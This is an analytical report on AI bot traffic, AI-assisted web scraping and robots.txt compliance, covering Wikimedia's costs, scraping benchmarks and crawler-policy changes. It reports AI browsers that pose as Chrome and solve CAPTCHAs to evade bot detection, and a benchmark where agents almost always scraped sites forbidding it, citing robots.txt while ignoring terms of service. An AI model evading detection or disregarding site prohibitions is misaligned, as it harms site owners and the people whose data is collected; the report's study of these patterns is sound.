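Site operators can measure how much bandwidth the traffic uses, which these surveys can't. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports in slides for a research group on internet measurement a 50% increase in bandwidth use since January 2024, "largely caused by bots". Engadget's article on the foundation's announcement, *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*, says the 50% applies to bandwidth for downloading multimedia content, and attributes the increase to programs collecting images, videos and articles to train AI models.

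Bots are expensive for Wikimedia because they request pages that its caches don't hold. The foundation has two primary data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of recently requested pages closer to readers. People tend to read what other people are reading, so a nearby cache can often supply the page. A crawler works through the whole collection, including articles that nobody has opened for weeks, which have to come from a primary data centre. Bots also crawl parts of the infrastructure that few readers see, such as the bug tracker and the code review platform.

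Bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only about 35% of its pageviews, according to EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia’s resources and infrastructure capacity*. If the two percentages cover comparable requests, a bot's pageview is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive, so a site's bills can rise faster than the bots' share of its visits.

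Wikimedia's network, which serves about 25 billion pageviews a month, can absorb spikes in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, readers rushed to his article and to a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and the network handled the load. Constant crawling uses up some of the capacity Wikimedia reserves for such spikes.

Wikipedia lost about 5% of its referrals from search because of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results, University of Washington researchers estimate in a paper covered in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure. If the finding is right, bots' share of Wikipedia's traffic would rise a little even if they made no extra requests.

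On 10 October 2026, Qué!'s *Wikipedia denuncia el ataque de agentes de IA a sus servidores* reported that the Wikimedia Foundation had denounced an attack by AI agents on its servers in May and now considers the open, human-made internet broken. The incident can't extend the series of bandwidth figures, because those figures reflect training crawlers, which are a different kind of program. The series also starts more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

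### Disguised bots, new labels and interested measurers

Every count misses bots that pass for people. According to Fortune (2026), detection systems recognise a bot if it identifies itself or matches a known pattern, and AI browsers that imitate human behaviour do neither. TollBit's 2025 report names Perplexity's Comet browser and the scraping tools Firecrawl and Browserless as programs that appear in a site's logs as Chrome. They load advertisements and can solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

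AI companies can also buy pages from specialist scraping firms. 51Degrees would record those visits under another bot's name or as human. TollBit examined nearly 40 of these firms and reports that AI developers switch to more sophisticated methods when a site tries to block them. The newest issue of TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) covers the first half of 2026 and opens with scrapers and proxy networks, which send requests through other people's internet connections.

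Cloudflare's total includes some of these disguised bots because the company also looks at how visitors behave. TechnologyChecker found that 78.6% of the bot traffic in Radar's data claimed to come from Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human traffic. Counts that rely on declared names would miss all of those bots.

If a count misses the same proportion of bots every year, its growth rate is still right. The trouble starts when the proportion changes. More disguise makes growth look too small, while better detection makes it look too large because bots that were there all along enter the count. Three changes in Cloudflare's data in 2026 look like new labels:

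- In June, Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests jumped from below 2.5% to 12.7%. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had just begun to verify Claude's fetcher as Anthropic's.
- Between early September and 1 October, Cloudflare moved part of its past AI crawling from search to training. The training share for August went from 40.2% to 48.3%, and the search share fell by the same amount.
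- On 24 September, the bots' share of all requests rose by about two percentage points in one day. The step appeared simultaneously in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which is hard to explain by a change in what bots were doing.

Request counts are also a poor guide to how much content bots collect. The share of crawler requests that succeeded fell from 73.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 46.7% a year later, according to TechnologyChecker. Over the same period, the share that returned 4xx status codes, which mean the server refused the request or couldn't find the page, rose from 14.4% to 37.3%. A crawler that a site refuses twice adds two requests to the total but collects nothing.

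Most of those who measure bot traffic also profit from concern about bots. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* describes Cloudflare's one-click block for AI bots and its marketplace where crawlers pay for pages. HUMAN Security, DataDome and Thales sell protection, and TollBit sells access. This is a reason to distrust a striking number that only one of them reports. However, several companies found that AI bot traffic grew during 2025. TollBit found a sixfold rise relative to human visits, HUMAN Security found that AI traffic nearly tripled, and 51Degrees found that the AI share rose by more than half over a slightly later period. They disagree about the size of the increase, and the declining share in Known Agents' data is a reason not to assume that the growth continued everywhere in 2026.

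### How much of the growth chatbots caused

To show that ChatGPT set off the growth in bot traffic, we would need to know how fast that traffic was growing before November 2022. TollBit's series starts in the last quarter of 2024, and Cloudflare added its breakdowns by individual crawler to Radar only in July 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025).

The Dallas Express (2026) reports that bots made up about 20% of traffic before the generative AI boom. If this figure refers to all requests on Cloudflare's network, the bots' share rose by about ten percentage points before mid-2025 and by another five in the following year. If it refers to HTML requests, nearly all of the increase had happened by January 2025. User-triggered fetching was still tiny then, so people asking chatbots questions can't account for most of the rise on either reading. However, the 20% is a single round number and may have been measured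 by a different method.

Imperva, the Thales subsidiary behind the 51% and 53% figures, seems to have a longer record. According to The Biggish, 2024 was the first year in a decade in which Imperva counted more bot traffic than human traffic. That wording suggests that bots had also been in the majority earlier, long before anyone used a chatbot to read the web. If so, their share fell and then recovered, and a simple comparison of traffic before and after ChatGPT would depend heavily on the baseline year.

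Chatbots are more clearly connected to training crawls, since AI companies collect text to build the models behind them. But a company can crawl the web for a model that hardly anyone uses, and the multimedia files downloaded from Wikimedia may help train image and video generators as well as chatbots. The growth of training crawls is evidence of competition to build AI models, but it doesn't measure how many people use them.

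The causal evidence for user-triggered fetches is good even without a baseline from 2022, because ChatGPT-User's traffic follows people's routines. Belson describes a weekly pattern that became clearer from mid-February 2025 and a drop between June and August, when many students and office workers were away. There would be no reason for a crawler's traffic to drop over the summer if it ran on its own schedule.

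The number of fetches doesn't measure how many people use chatbots or how many questions they ask. Sandi Besen, an IBM researcher, estimates that a research agent may run 20 searches for one request, so fetches can multiply when the same people switch to more thorough tools. Answers drawn from a stored index add no fetches.

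## What people without coding skills can scrape with AI tools

People who can't program can now use AI tools to do much of the work of building a dataset from public web pages. The tools have been less reliable on sites that require a login, and the user still has to describe the data precisely and check the results.

In *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026) tried to measure how much a beginner can scrape with ordinary AI tools, and concluded that language models "have democratized web scraping". Their results support this for public pages, but only with one specialised agent for pages behind a login.

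### A benchmark of 35 websites

The researchers sorted 35 websites into five tiers of difficulty. The first tier was sites with simple public pages, such as Wikipedia, and the second was sites with more complicated public layouts, mostly news sites. The third was sites that require a username and password, such as Netflix and GitHub, and the fourth was sites that add another verification step, such as Amazon and Facebook. The hardest tier was demonstration pages for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from bots.

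They compared two ways of scraping. In the first, the user asks a language model for a Python script, runs it and asks the model for corrections. These scripts used BeautifulSoup, a library that picks items out of a page's HTML, or Scrapy, which can also follow links through a site. In the second, the user types a goal and an agent does the whole job. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general chatbot model with browsing tools, and Simular.ai, a specialised agent that operates a real browser.

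Each tool had up to three tries at each site, and a run succeeded only if its output was complete and correct. The table gives the average success rates. The table's site counts come from the paper's list of 36 sites.

| Type of page | Sites listed | BeautifulSoup script | Scrapy script | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simular.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple public pages | 4 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
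| Complex public pages | 7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Simple login | 10 | not supported | not supported | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Complex login | 10 | not supported | not supported | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| CAPTCHA demonstrations | 5 | not supported | not supported | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On simple pages, the scripts finished in under 2 seconds and the agents took 10 to 20. The difference hardly matters for one page, but a catalogue of 5,000 products would take less than three hours at 2 seconds a page and almost 21 hours at 15 seconds.

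The researchers also rated the manual effort each tool required as low (at most one retry), medium (two to four) or high (five or more, or substantial debugging). Scripts took medium effort on public pages. Simular.ai took low effort on public pages and medium effort on logins. Claude took low effort on simple pages, medium on complex ones and high on every login tier. Both agents took high effort on the CAPTCHA pages.

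### How far the scores support the conclusion

On public pages with simple layouts, a beginner could get a result from either agent at the first or second attempt, and Simular.ai did equally well on complex layouts. BeautifulSoup scripts also worked most of the time for users willing to run code.

The evidence that people without coding skills can scrape with AI tools is much weaker for sites that require logins. Claude failed in four out of five runs on simple logins and in almost nine out of ten on complex ones, although Bhardwaj and colleagues write that agents are the only approaches that "consistently succeed on complex and protected websites". Claude also had a high effort rating on these sites, which doesn't fit the claim in the abstract that users can get results with fewer than five changes to the prompt. Simular.ai succeeded in about two-thirds of login runs, but most people who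 try AI scraping will probably start with a general chatbot.

Neither agent could reliably handle the CAPTCHA pages, though each score comes from at most 15 runs, with three tries on each of five pages. A single success in 15 runs would give a score of 0.07. Claude scored 0.05, so the researchers must have calculated the score in some other way, perhaps by giving partial credit.

The paper's description of the agents' task also doesn't match the prompts printed in its appendix. According to its method description, each tool extracted items such as article titles and prices. Under the prompts, the agents had to open a list of home pages, confirm that each had loaded by looking for a keyword or title, and record success or failure. For the login tiers, they had to sign in to test accounts and look for the profile name. None of the printed prompts required them to go through a catalogue or fill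 a table with products. If those were the only prompts, the agents' scores measure how often they reached a page, not how well they collected data from it.

No beginners took part in the study. The researchers imitated them with basic prompts and assumed a user who can run a Python script and manage login details. A real beginner might give up sooner, or accept a wrong answer that a researcher would have noticed.

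### Newer agents and more realistic tasks

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so its scores probably understate what a general chatbot can do now. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on live, everyday digital tasks, reports pass rates of 22% for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, 49% for Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and 55% for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on 300 web tasks and gives credit for partly finished work, reports scores of 75% for Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and 73.5% for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Neither of these general tests measures how complete a scraped dataset is.

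*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) found that long research tasks were still too hard for AI agents, which had to gather information from the web, organise it and display it. The test included two AI browsers, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most of them almost never completed a task in full.

*Making Failure Safe* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to ordinary scraping, with 80 tasks that involve public data. Every method received the address of a suitable source and a list of the fields to collect. A language model that read the page and filled in the fields passed 81% of the tasks, and a similar method that first cleaned up the page passed 80%. ScrapeGraphAI, a popular scraping library built around language models, passed 17.5%. Chen's own system passed 50%, but it was faster and made no calls to a language model while collecting data.

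A pass in this test is easier to get than a success in the 35-site benchmark. Chen's quality score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.60 is enough. A table with the right columns and invented values could earn:

```
all expected fields present     0.35
no field left empty             0.25
no attachments expected         0.10
no errors during the run        0.10
total                           0.80
```

The remaining 0.20 depends on keyword overlap with the requested fields. No part of the score compares the collected values with the page.

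Chen also tested the system with only a written description of the data, which is how a beginner might start. On a larger set of 138 tasks, an unrestricted language model passed 52% and Chen's system passed 55%. The tests differ in other ways too, so the vaguer request doesn't explain all of the drop from 81%. Still, the drop suggests that finding the right source and naming the fields remain a large part of the work.

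*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could write extraction rules on one page and apply them to similar pages, which is how scrapers usually handle a large site. It used 15 websites, all of which had given permission. Performance was measured by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses items or returns wrong ones. The best system scored about 49, and human experts scored about 87. That system used GPT-4o, another old model, so the gap may have narrowed since.

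Errors in scraped data can be hard to notice. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Using LLMs for Scraping Web UIs*, Krosnick and Oney (2023) describe giving ChatGPT the text of a film's web page and asking for the actors. It listed 17 correctly and left out one. When told one was missing, it added an actor who didn't exist. They warned that people may stop checking a tool that is right most of the time. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but a user who collects 5,000 rows can't compare each one with its source.

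### Who uses these tools

There is much less evidence about who uses AI scraping tools than about what the tools can do. The largest record comes from the ScrapeGraphAI library, which sent usage reports to its makers by default. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) describes about 9 million of these reports from the second and third quarters of 2025 and mentions price monitoring, property listings and market research among the uses.

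A few large operations may account for more than half of the nine million recorded scraping events, since nearly five million came from two templates, both aimed at busy Chinese shopping sites. Brach and colleagues did not link the reports to user accounts or release the codes that identify each installation, so the events can't be used to count users. ScrapeGraphAI is also a programming library, so its users must know at least a little code or have a chatbot write it for them.

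The rest of the data is more varied. Brach and colleagues kept at most five examples of each template so that the large operations wouldn't dominate their dataset. This left 93,695 examples with 25,453 templates, from more than 8,000 web domains. Book retailers and academic publishers were among the largest sources. People clearly use the library for many different jobs, but the data can't show how many of them could have written a scraper themselves.

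*How Non-Coding Journalists Can Build Web Scrapers With AI*, a Pulitzer Center guide republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, draws on investigations that the center supported. For a study of a deep-sea mining company's public messaging, the center's data team asked ChatGPT for a script to save the title, date and web address of every press release. The team gave ChatGPT the first page of the list, and it worked out the address pattern for the other pages.

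An investigation of shark meat purchases by public bodies in Brazil was harder because São Paulo's procurement database shows its records only after the user fills in a search form. The team used ChatGPT to build three scrapers. One collected the list of tenders, another opened each tender, and the last opened the events recorded under each tender and searched them for words such as "cação" and "peixe" (fish).

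Although the guide's title refers to scraping without coding, the work it describes takes a lot of technical knowledge. Reporters have to work out whether the data is in the page's HTML or loads later, and find the relevant buttons and menus in the page's code. They also have to install Python, run the script from a command line and paste error messages back into the chat. For pages that need interaction, the guide recommends browser automation tools such as Selenium, which Bhardwaj and colleagues left out of their benchmark as too hard for beginners to set up. With a chatbot's help, some beginners may therefore get further with scripts than the benchmark suggests.

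People could also scrape without code before ChatGPT. Krosnick and Oney describe browser extensions and research tools that let users point at examples of the data they want. According to GIJN, commercial scrapers mostly target popular kinds of site, such as shops, social media and hotel platforms, and often fail on awkward government databases. Language models have probably made more difference on sites like these databases than on large online shops.

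*LLM-Based Web Data Collection for Research Dataset Creation* (Berkane, Charpignon and Majumder, 2025) describes a system for researchers that starts from a written description of a dataset. It writes search queries, finds pages, extracts the data and checks its quality, and the user can inspect and correct its decisions as it works. In tests on three collection tasks, it greatly outperformed existing methods. Chen cites gains of 74.3 and 38.5 points in F1. *AutoData* (2025) describes a system that also needs only one written instruction and divides the work among several agents.

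### Benefits and privacy costs

The best-documented benefits are for journalists and researchers, who often have questions that public records could answer but lack the time or money to copy the records by hand. GIJN suggests first asking the data's owner and, in some countries, filing a freedom of information request. Scraping helps when those requests fail. Small firms could also benefit, for example by tracking competitors' prices without hiring a programmer. The evidence for this is weaker because the ScrapeGraphAI data shows how businesses use the tool but not how large they are.

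Easier scraping harms people and websites that relied on it being difficult. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the technical barrier a "natural filter" that limited large-scale scraping to skilled developers. A public page can still give its subject some privacy if nobody is likely to combine information from thousands of pages like it. Once that takes little effort, the same page exposes its subject to more strangers.

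Many people write their email addresses in a form that simple programs miss, so addresses are a good test of how much the effort of scraping information protects it. In *Beyond "[at]"*, Huang, Li and Liu (2026) studied the addresses of 17,712 computer scientists. They estimate that a program looking only for addresses in the standard format would find 52% of them. One that also recognised common substitutions, such as "at" for the @ sign, would find 75%. If it could also load pages as a browser does and decode hidden text, it would find 94%.

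Most of that increase does not depend on AI, since conventional software can load pages and decode text. Huang and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of addresses require a program to follow a written description, such as "my surname, then the at sign". AI tools let people without coding skills build the more capable kind of collector. The percentages are based on how the addresses were written, not on tests of competing scrapers, and they assume that the program has already reached the right page.

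The scraping tools can create privacy problems of their own. By default, the ScrapeGraphAI library sent its makers reports that included the user's request, the content of the scraped page and the model's answer. Brach and colleagues, who audited these fields, acknowledge that all three can contain personal data. A user who never changed the setting may have shared other people's details without realising it.

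Beginners may also not know that a site forbids scraping, and their agent may not tell them. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six agents a plain instruction to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping in their terms of service or robots.txt. Five of the agents, including ones built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, almost never refrained from scraping, while Grok refrained in 11% of cases.

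Human participants given a similar choice declined to scrape 48.9% of the prohibited sites. But they also declined 38.9% of sites with no explicit prohibition, so much of their restraint came from general caution rather than knowledge of the rules. Using an agent removes that caution without adding a reliable check of the rules. When agents explained why they had gone ahead with scraping a prohibited site, about 70% of the explanations relied on robots.txt permitting it and disregarded the terms of service.

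Sites can still defend themselves if they can recognise agents. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a classifier used request timing, connection details and behaviour on the page to tell agents, crawlers and people apart. It made no errors, but the test covered only six agent frameworks on the researchers' own site. And although a person may need only a prompt to scrape a small site, the site would need someone to install and maintain a classifier like this.

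### What data protection authorities have said

In the European Union, personal data keeps its legal protection even when someone puts it on a public page. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The board warns that people often don't know their data is being scraped, which puts their rights at particular risk. It took comments on the draft until 30 October.

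*Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the draft confirms that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever scraping collects personal data, which it almost always does. Developers can't realistically rely on consent from everyone whose data appears on the web. The most likely legal basis is "legitimate interests", which requires an organisation to weigh its reasons for using the data against the rights of the people concerned.

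In the draft, the EDPB also tells AI developers to avoid sites that use robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA to refuse scraping, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. Other steps to limit the data collected include using synthetic data and skipping websites for minors. If the final version keeps the advice on robots.txt, ignoring the file could count against a developer in a data protection case, even though the file cannot stop a scraper.

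EPIC, a US privacy group, wants the guidelines to go further and objects that there is "nothing innovative in violating people's privacy to make more money". In Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026), the scraping company's legal chief makes the opposite complaint, arguing that turning robots.txt into a legal barrier would "disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies". Zyte has a commercial interest in easy scraping, but the concern about competition is reasonable, since companies that collected data before the rules tightened would have an advantage over newcomers.

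The draft is about scraping to train generative AI, so it offers little direct guidance to someone who uses an AI agent to build a spreadsheet. The GDPR can still apply to them. A shop owner who collects competitors' prices may gather no personal data, but one who collects product reviewers' names and comments would need a legal basis.

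## Do bots obey robots.txt? A controlled test on university websites

Bots complied less with robots.txt as its rules became stricter, according to an experiment that Kim and colleagues ran on a university website in early 2025. Companies that monitor bots have since published noncompliance rates ranging from 1.5% to 42%. Much of this variation is because the companies count different things.

### Four robots.txt files on one busy site

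Kim and colleagues had server logs from 36 websites at their university, with about 3.9 million requests. The logs could show whether a bot visited pages that a site had disallowed, but not what it would have done under different rules. So the researchers chose one busy site and gave it four robots.txt files in turn, each for two weeks. One set almost no limits, as a baseline. The next specified a delay between requests, another allowed access only to certain pages, and the strictest disallowed most bots from the whole site.

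They scored the bots with a compliance ratio, which runs from 0 to 1 and has a different definition for each rule:

| Rule | Compliance ratio | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between requests | Share of the gaps between requests that were long enough | 0.618 |
| Visit only certain pages | Share of requests that stayed within the permitted pages | 0.314 |
| Visit nothing | Share of requests that were for robots.txt itself | 0.261 |

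If a file asks for 30 seconds between requests and a bot's requests come 10, 45, 60 and 5 seconds apart, two of the four gaps are long enough and the bot scores 0.5. Under the full ban, robots.txt is the only file a bot may still request, so any other request counts against it:

```
compliance under a full ban = requests for robots.txt / all requests

1 request for robots.txt and 9 for pages:   1 / 10 = 0.1
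```

### What the averages mean

Average compliance falls from one rule to the next, and Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. But some of the drop comes from how compliance is defined. A bot that visits once an hour counts as complying with a 30-second delay even if it never reads robots.txt. The delay rule also isn't part of RFC 9309, the official robots.txt standard, so a crawler can ignore the delay rule and still follow the standard fully.

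Under the rule about certain pages, a bot can also get credit by chance. A bot that never reads robots.txt would score about 0.33 if a third of its usual visits went to the permitted pages, but it would score 0 under the full ban. The drop from 0.314 to 0.261 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pages the bots visited during the baseline weeks.

Nor does 0.261 mean that bots obeyed the ban about a quarter of the time. It means that about a quarter of requests, on average, were for robots.txt. The ratio can be harsh on an obedient bot, because the standard lets crawlers rely on a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours. Consider a crawler that takes 100 pages on the first day of the ban, still using yesterday's file, and takes none afterwards. If it also reads robots.txt once a day for the full two weeks, it scores:

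```
14 / (14 + 100) = 0.12
```

A bot that requested robots.txt 900 times and fetched 100 banned pages would score 0.9. The ratio is most useful for comparing a bot's behaviour under the ban with its behaviour in the baseline weeks.

Comparing periods is also hard because the four files ran one after another and bots don't visit at a steady rate. TollBit (2025) describes training crawlers that scrape intensively for a while and then go nearly dormant, probably because a company is collecting data for a particular model. GPTBot had one such burst from late May to the end of June 2025. A burst within one two-week period could change the average for that rule even if no bot had changed its policy. A second site with an unchanged file would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of these bursts.

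### Why AI assistants scored 1.000 and rarely checked the file

AI assistants, which fetch pages when a user's request triggers them, had a perfect compliance score of 1.000 under the full ban. Known Agents puts ChatGPT-User in this category. But Kim and colleagues found that AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt less often than other kinds of bot.

Both findings can be true because the compliance ratio ignores time. A fetcher that requests robots.txt once in two weeks and requests nothing else scores 1/1, or 1.000. A crawler that checks the file every hour over the same two weeks and fetches one banned page each time scores only 0.5, although it checked 336 times.

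So a bot can get a perfect score after making very few requests. User-triggered fetchers visit a site only when somebody's question leads there, and a university site that has just banned them may get few such visits. The result is stronger evidence that the assistants stayed away from this site than that they would avoid a newspaper's, where thousands of users might ask about the same story in a day.

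A bot that rarely checks robots.txt can miss a change in a site's rules. If it relies on a week-old copy, it can keep opening pages for days after the owner has disallowed them. But a bot that isn't visiting the site has no reason to check. It would be more useful to measure the age of the bot's copy when it requests a page, but server logs show that only indirectly. A company might also use one program to read robots.txt and share the rules with its other programs, in which case the logs would rarely show the fetcher itself requesting the file.

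### Exempt bots and false names

The ban exempted eight bots, and this complicates the averages for whole categories. When an exempt bot opens an ordinary page, it breaks no rule, but the formula still counts the visit as non-compliance. Take a category with two bots, both of them obedient:

```
                       robots.txt    pages    ratio
banned bot                 10           0      1.00
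exempt bot                 10         980      0.01

average of the two ratios:                     0.51
all requests together:     20 / 1,000        = 0.02
```

Any category average that includes exempt bots is therefore too low, by an amount that depends on whether the average weights each bot or each request equally. Sites usually exempt search engines because they want to stay in search results, so scores for search engine crawlers need the most care. This problem can't explain the assistants' score of 1.000, because counting permitted visits as violations could only have lowered it.

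False user-agent strings can distort the scores in either direction. Suppose the real GPTBot requests robots.txt 14 times during the ban and fetches nothing else, while a scraper using GPTBot's name fetches 126 pages. The log would contain 140 requests from "GPTBot", giving a ratio of 0.1, although OpenAI's crawler obeyed the rule. Researchers can remove some of the false requests by checking which network each request came from, as Seiden and colleagues did with Googlebot.

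It is harder to correct for visits that an AI company makes under a browser's name or buys from a scraping firm. These visits don't count against the company's declared bots, so it could have a perfect compliance ratio and still obtain pages the site had closed to it.

A bot can also identify itself truthfully by a name that nobody has documented. TollBit recorded about 45 million requests across its publishers' sites from a visitor that called itself "Google". The visitor appeared in the logs when TollBit's staff used Gemini to search a site. Google's documentation didn't mention the name at the time, and the requests came from IP addresses missing from Google's published list. TollBit confirmed the owner with a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for an address. Publishers who wrote their rules from Google's documentation would not have known to include this bot.

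### TollBit's count of ignored rules

TollBit has tracked bots that ignore robots.txt rules on publishers' sites since late 2024. The figures below for 2024 and mid-2025 come from its report on the second quarter of 2025. Digiday gives TollBit's results for the end of 2025, and PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers the first half of 2026.

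| Period | Bots counted | Share that bypassed robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | All AI bots | 3.3% of requests |
| Second quarter of 2025 | All AI bots | 13.26% of requests |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | All AI bots | 30% of requests |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | ChatGPT-User | 42% of requests |
| First half of 2026 | AI page fetchers on European sites | About 15% of fetchers |

In the first three rows, the rate rises ninefold in a year. Bots may have become less obedient, but the rate can also rise because publishers write more rules. For example, suppose a bot ignores robots.txt completely and makes 100 requests to each of ten sites. If one site disallows it, 10% of its requests bypass robots.txt. If two more sites add the same rule, the figure rises to 30%, even though the bot behaves exactly as before.

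TollBit counted over 26 million bypasses in March 2025 alone, but it also reported that more publishers were trying to block bots early that year. AI bots did take more pages against publishers' stated wishes. To find out how much of the increase came from changes in the bots' behavior, TollBit would have to divide the bypasses by the number of requests to sites that had a rule against the bot in question, and follow the same sites over time.

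The 42% for ChatGPT-User contrasts with the 1.000 that AI assistants scored on the university site. TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI withdrew its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, but only about three weeks of the quarter remained, so the new policy is unlikely to explain most of the 42%. The kind of site probably matters more. TollBit's clients are publishers whose articles chatbot users often ask about, and many of them disallow AI bots by name.

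In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) studied 18 bots used by language model services, along with 582,281 robots.txt files. They found cases where ChatGPT-User ignored the file and opened restricted content. This evidence from outside the industry makes it less likely that TollBit's result is just a product of its counting method, although these cases can't confirm a rate.

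The 2026 figure does not mean that compliance improved. PPC Land describes it as the share of identified page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses, while the earlier figures are shares of requests. The 2026 figure also covers only European sites. The same report found that ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. This figure counts sites, so a single visit to a disallowed page may be enough for a site to be included. A bot that visits often will therefore tend to look worse than one that visits rarely, even if both are equally likely to ignore robots.txt on a given visit.

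A low count doesn't prove good behaviour either because, as PPC Land points out, a bot can't break a rule that a site hasn't set. Only 9% of European sites in the report disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. For Perplexity-User, the figures are 13% and 26%.

### Why Known Agents found 98.5% compliance

Bots followed robots.txt rules 98.5% of the time on the more than 5,000 sites in Known Agents' index, as of August 2026. The figure covers every kind of bot, including the conventional search engine and marketing crawlers that make up more than 40% of the index's bot traffic. If those crawlers mostly obey, or if few sites restrict them, their traffic could mask poor compliance by AI bots.

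They could not hide a rate as high as TollBit's. If the 98.5% is a share of visits, 1.5% of bot visits broke a rule. AI bots account for 28% of bot traffic in the index, so even if they committed every violation, the rate among them would be:

```
1.5% / 28% = 5.4%
```

This is far below the 30% that TollBit found at the end of 2025. The most likely reason is again that the two companies have different clients. News publishers restrict AI bots much more than the average site does. If Known Agents counts visits to unrestricted pages as compliant, its compliance rate will be high on most sites regardless of how bots treat bans.

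Both companies also have something to gain from their results. Known Agents sells a service that writes and updates robots.txt files, which is worth more if bots obey them. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, which websites have more reason to buy if bots ignore robots.txt.

Two sources without such a product are closer to TollBit's view. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that robots.txt has limited effect because some crawlers don't respond to it. The Engelberg Center at New York University surveyed operators of online collections and found that robots.txt does not currently prevent bots from overwhelming the collections. Many operators noticed the growth in bot traffic only when it knocked their collection offline. They described bots arriving in short swarms, some clearly named and others hiding their source. They had begun screening visitors by IP address, location and user-agent string.

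However, the survey doesn't measure compliance. A bot can obey every rule in a robots.txt file and still overload a server if the file allows crawling and sets no limit on how fast bots can do it, or if many compliant bots arrive at once.

### How often crawlers read the file

In late 2026, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publishers' properties, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. The figures come from ScalePost, which tracks AI activity on publishers' sites, and appear in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). From that share alone, the crawlers seem to rarely check the rules.

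However, a crawler that reads robots.txt once and then fetches 666 permitted pages has obeyed the file perfectly, even though only 0.15% of its requests were for robots.txt. Kim and colleagues used the same fraction as ScalePost to score bots under the full ban, where 0.0015 would be a terrible result. On a site that leaves its pages open, this fraction doesn't measure obedience.

The same numbers can be turned into a rate of checking:

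```
requests for robots.txt:            1 billion × 0.15%   = 1.5 million in 30 days
per day:                            1.5 million / 30    = 50,000
per property and company, per day:  50,000 / (50 × 4)   = 250
```

That is one check about every six minutes, while roughly one a day is enough to meet the standard. The true average is somewhat lower because ScalePost tracked more than 50 properties. Each company also runs several bots on many machines, and one property may have several web addresses, each with its own robots.txt file. Even so, the figure is no reason to think these companies as a group neglect the file.

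An average over four companies could still hide one crawler that checks robots.txt constantly and another that never does. A crawler can also download the file often and disregard it. To detect that, a site has to compare each request with the rules that applied to that bot at the time. According to PPC Land, Microsoft added a check for robots.txt violations to Clarity, its website analytics tool, in June 2026, so site owners can now look for violations without studying their own logs.

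## ChatGPT's page fetcher and the exemption for user requests

Since December 2025, OpenAI has said robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. If the bot visits disallowed pages, OpenAI is therefore not necessarily violating its stated policy. Google and Perplexity exempt their fetchers for the same reason, while Anthropic says its fetcher follows robots.txt.

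### How OpenAI's rule changed

When Kim and colleagues ran their university experiment in early 2025, OpenAI still promised that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt. Cloudflare tested the bot that year and reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the bot requested the file and stopped when the site disallowed it.

OpenAI revised its documentation on 9 December 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025) described the edits, which Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, had spotted. OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User from a sentence about managing its bots through robots.txt, leaving only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. For ChatGPT-User, OpenAI now writes: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." The company also added custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT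 that people set up for particular tasks, to its description of the bot's role.

PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* (2025) took the edit to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore robots.txt, but OpenAI's wording is vaguer. "May not apply" lets the company follow the file in some cases and disregard it in others, and site owners can't tell which cases are which.

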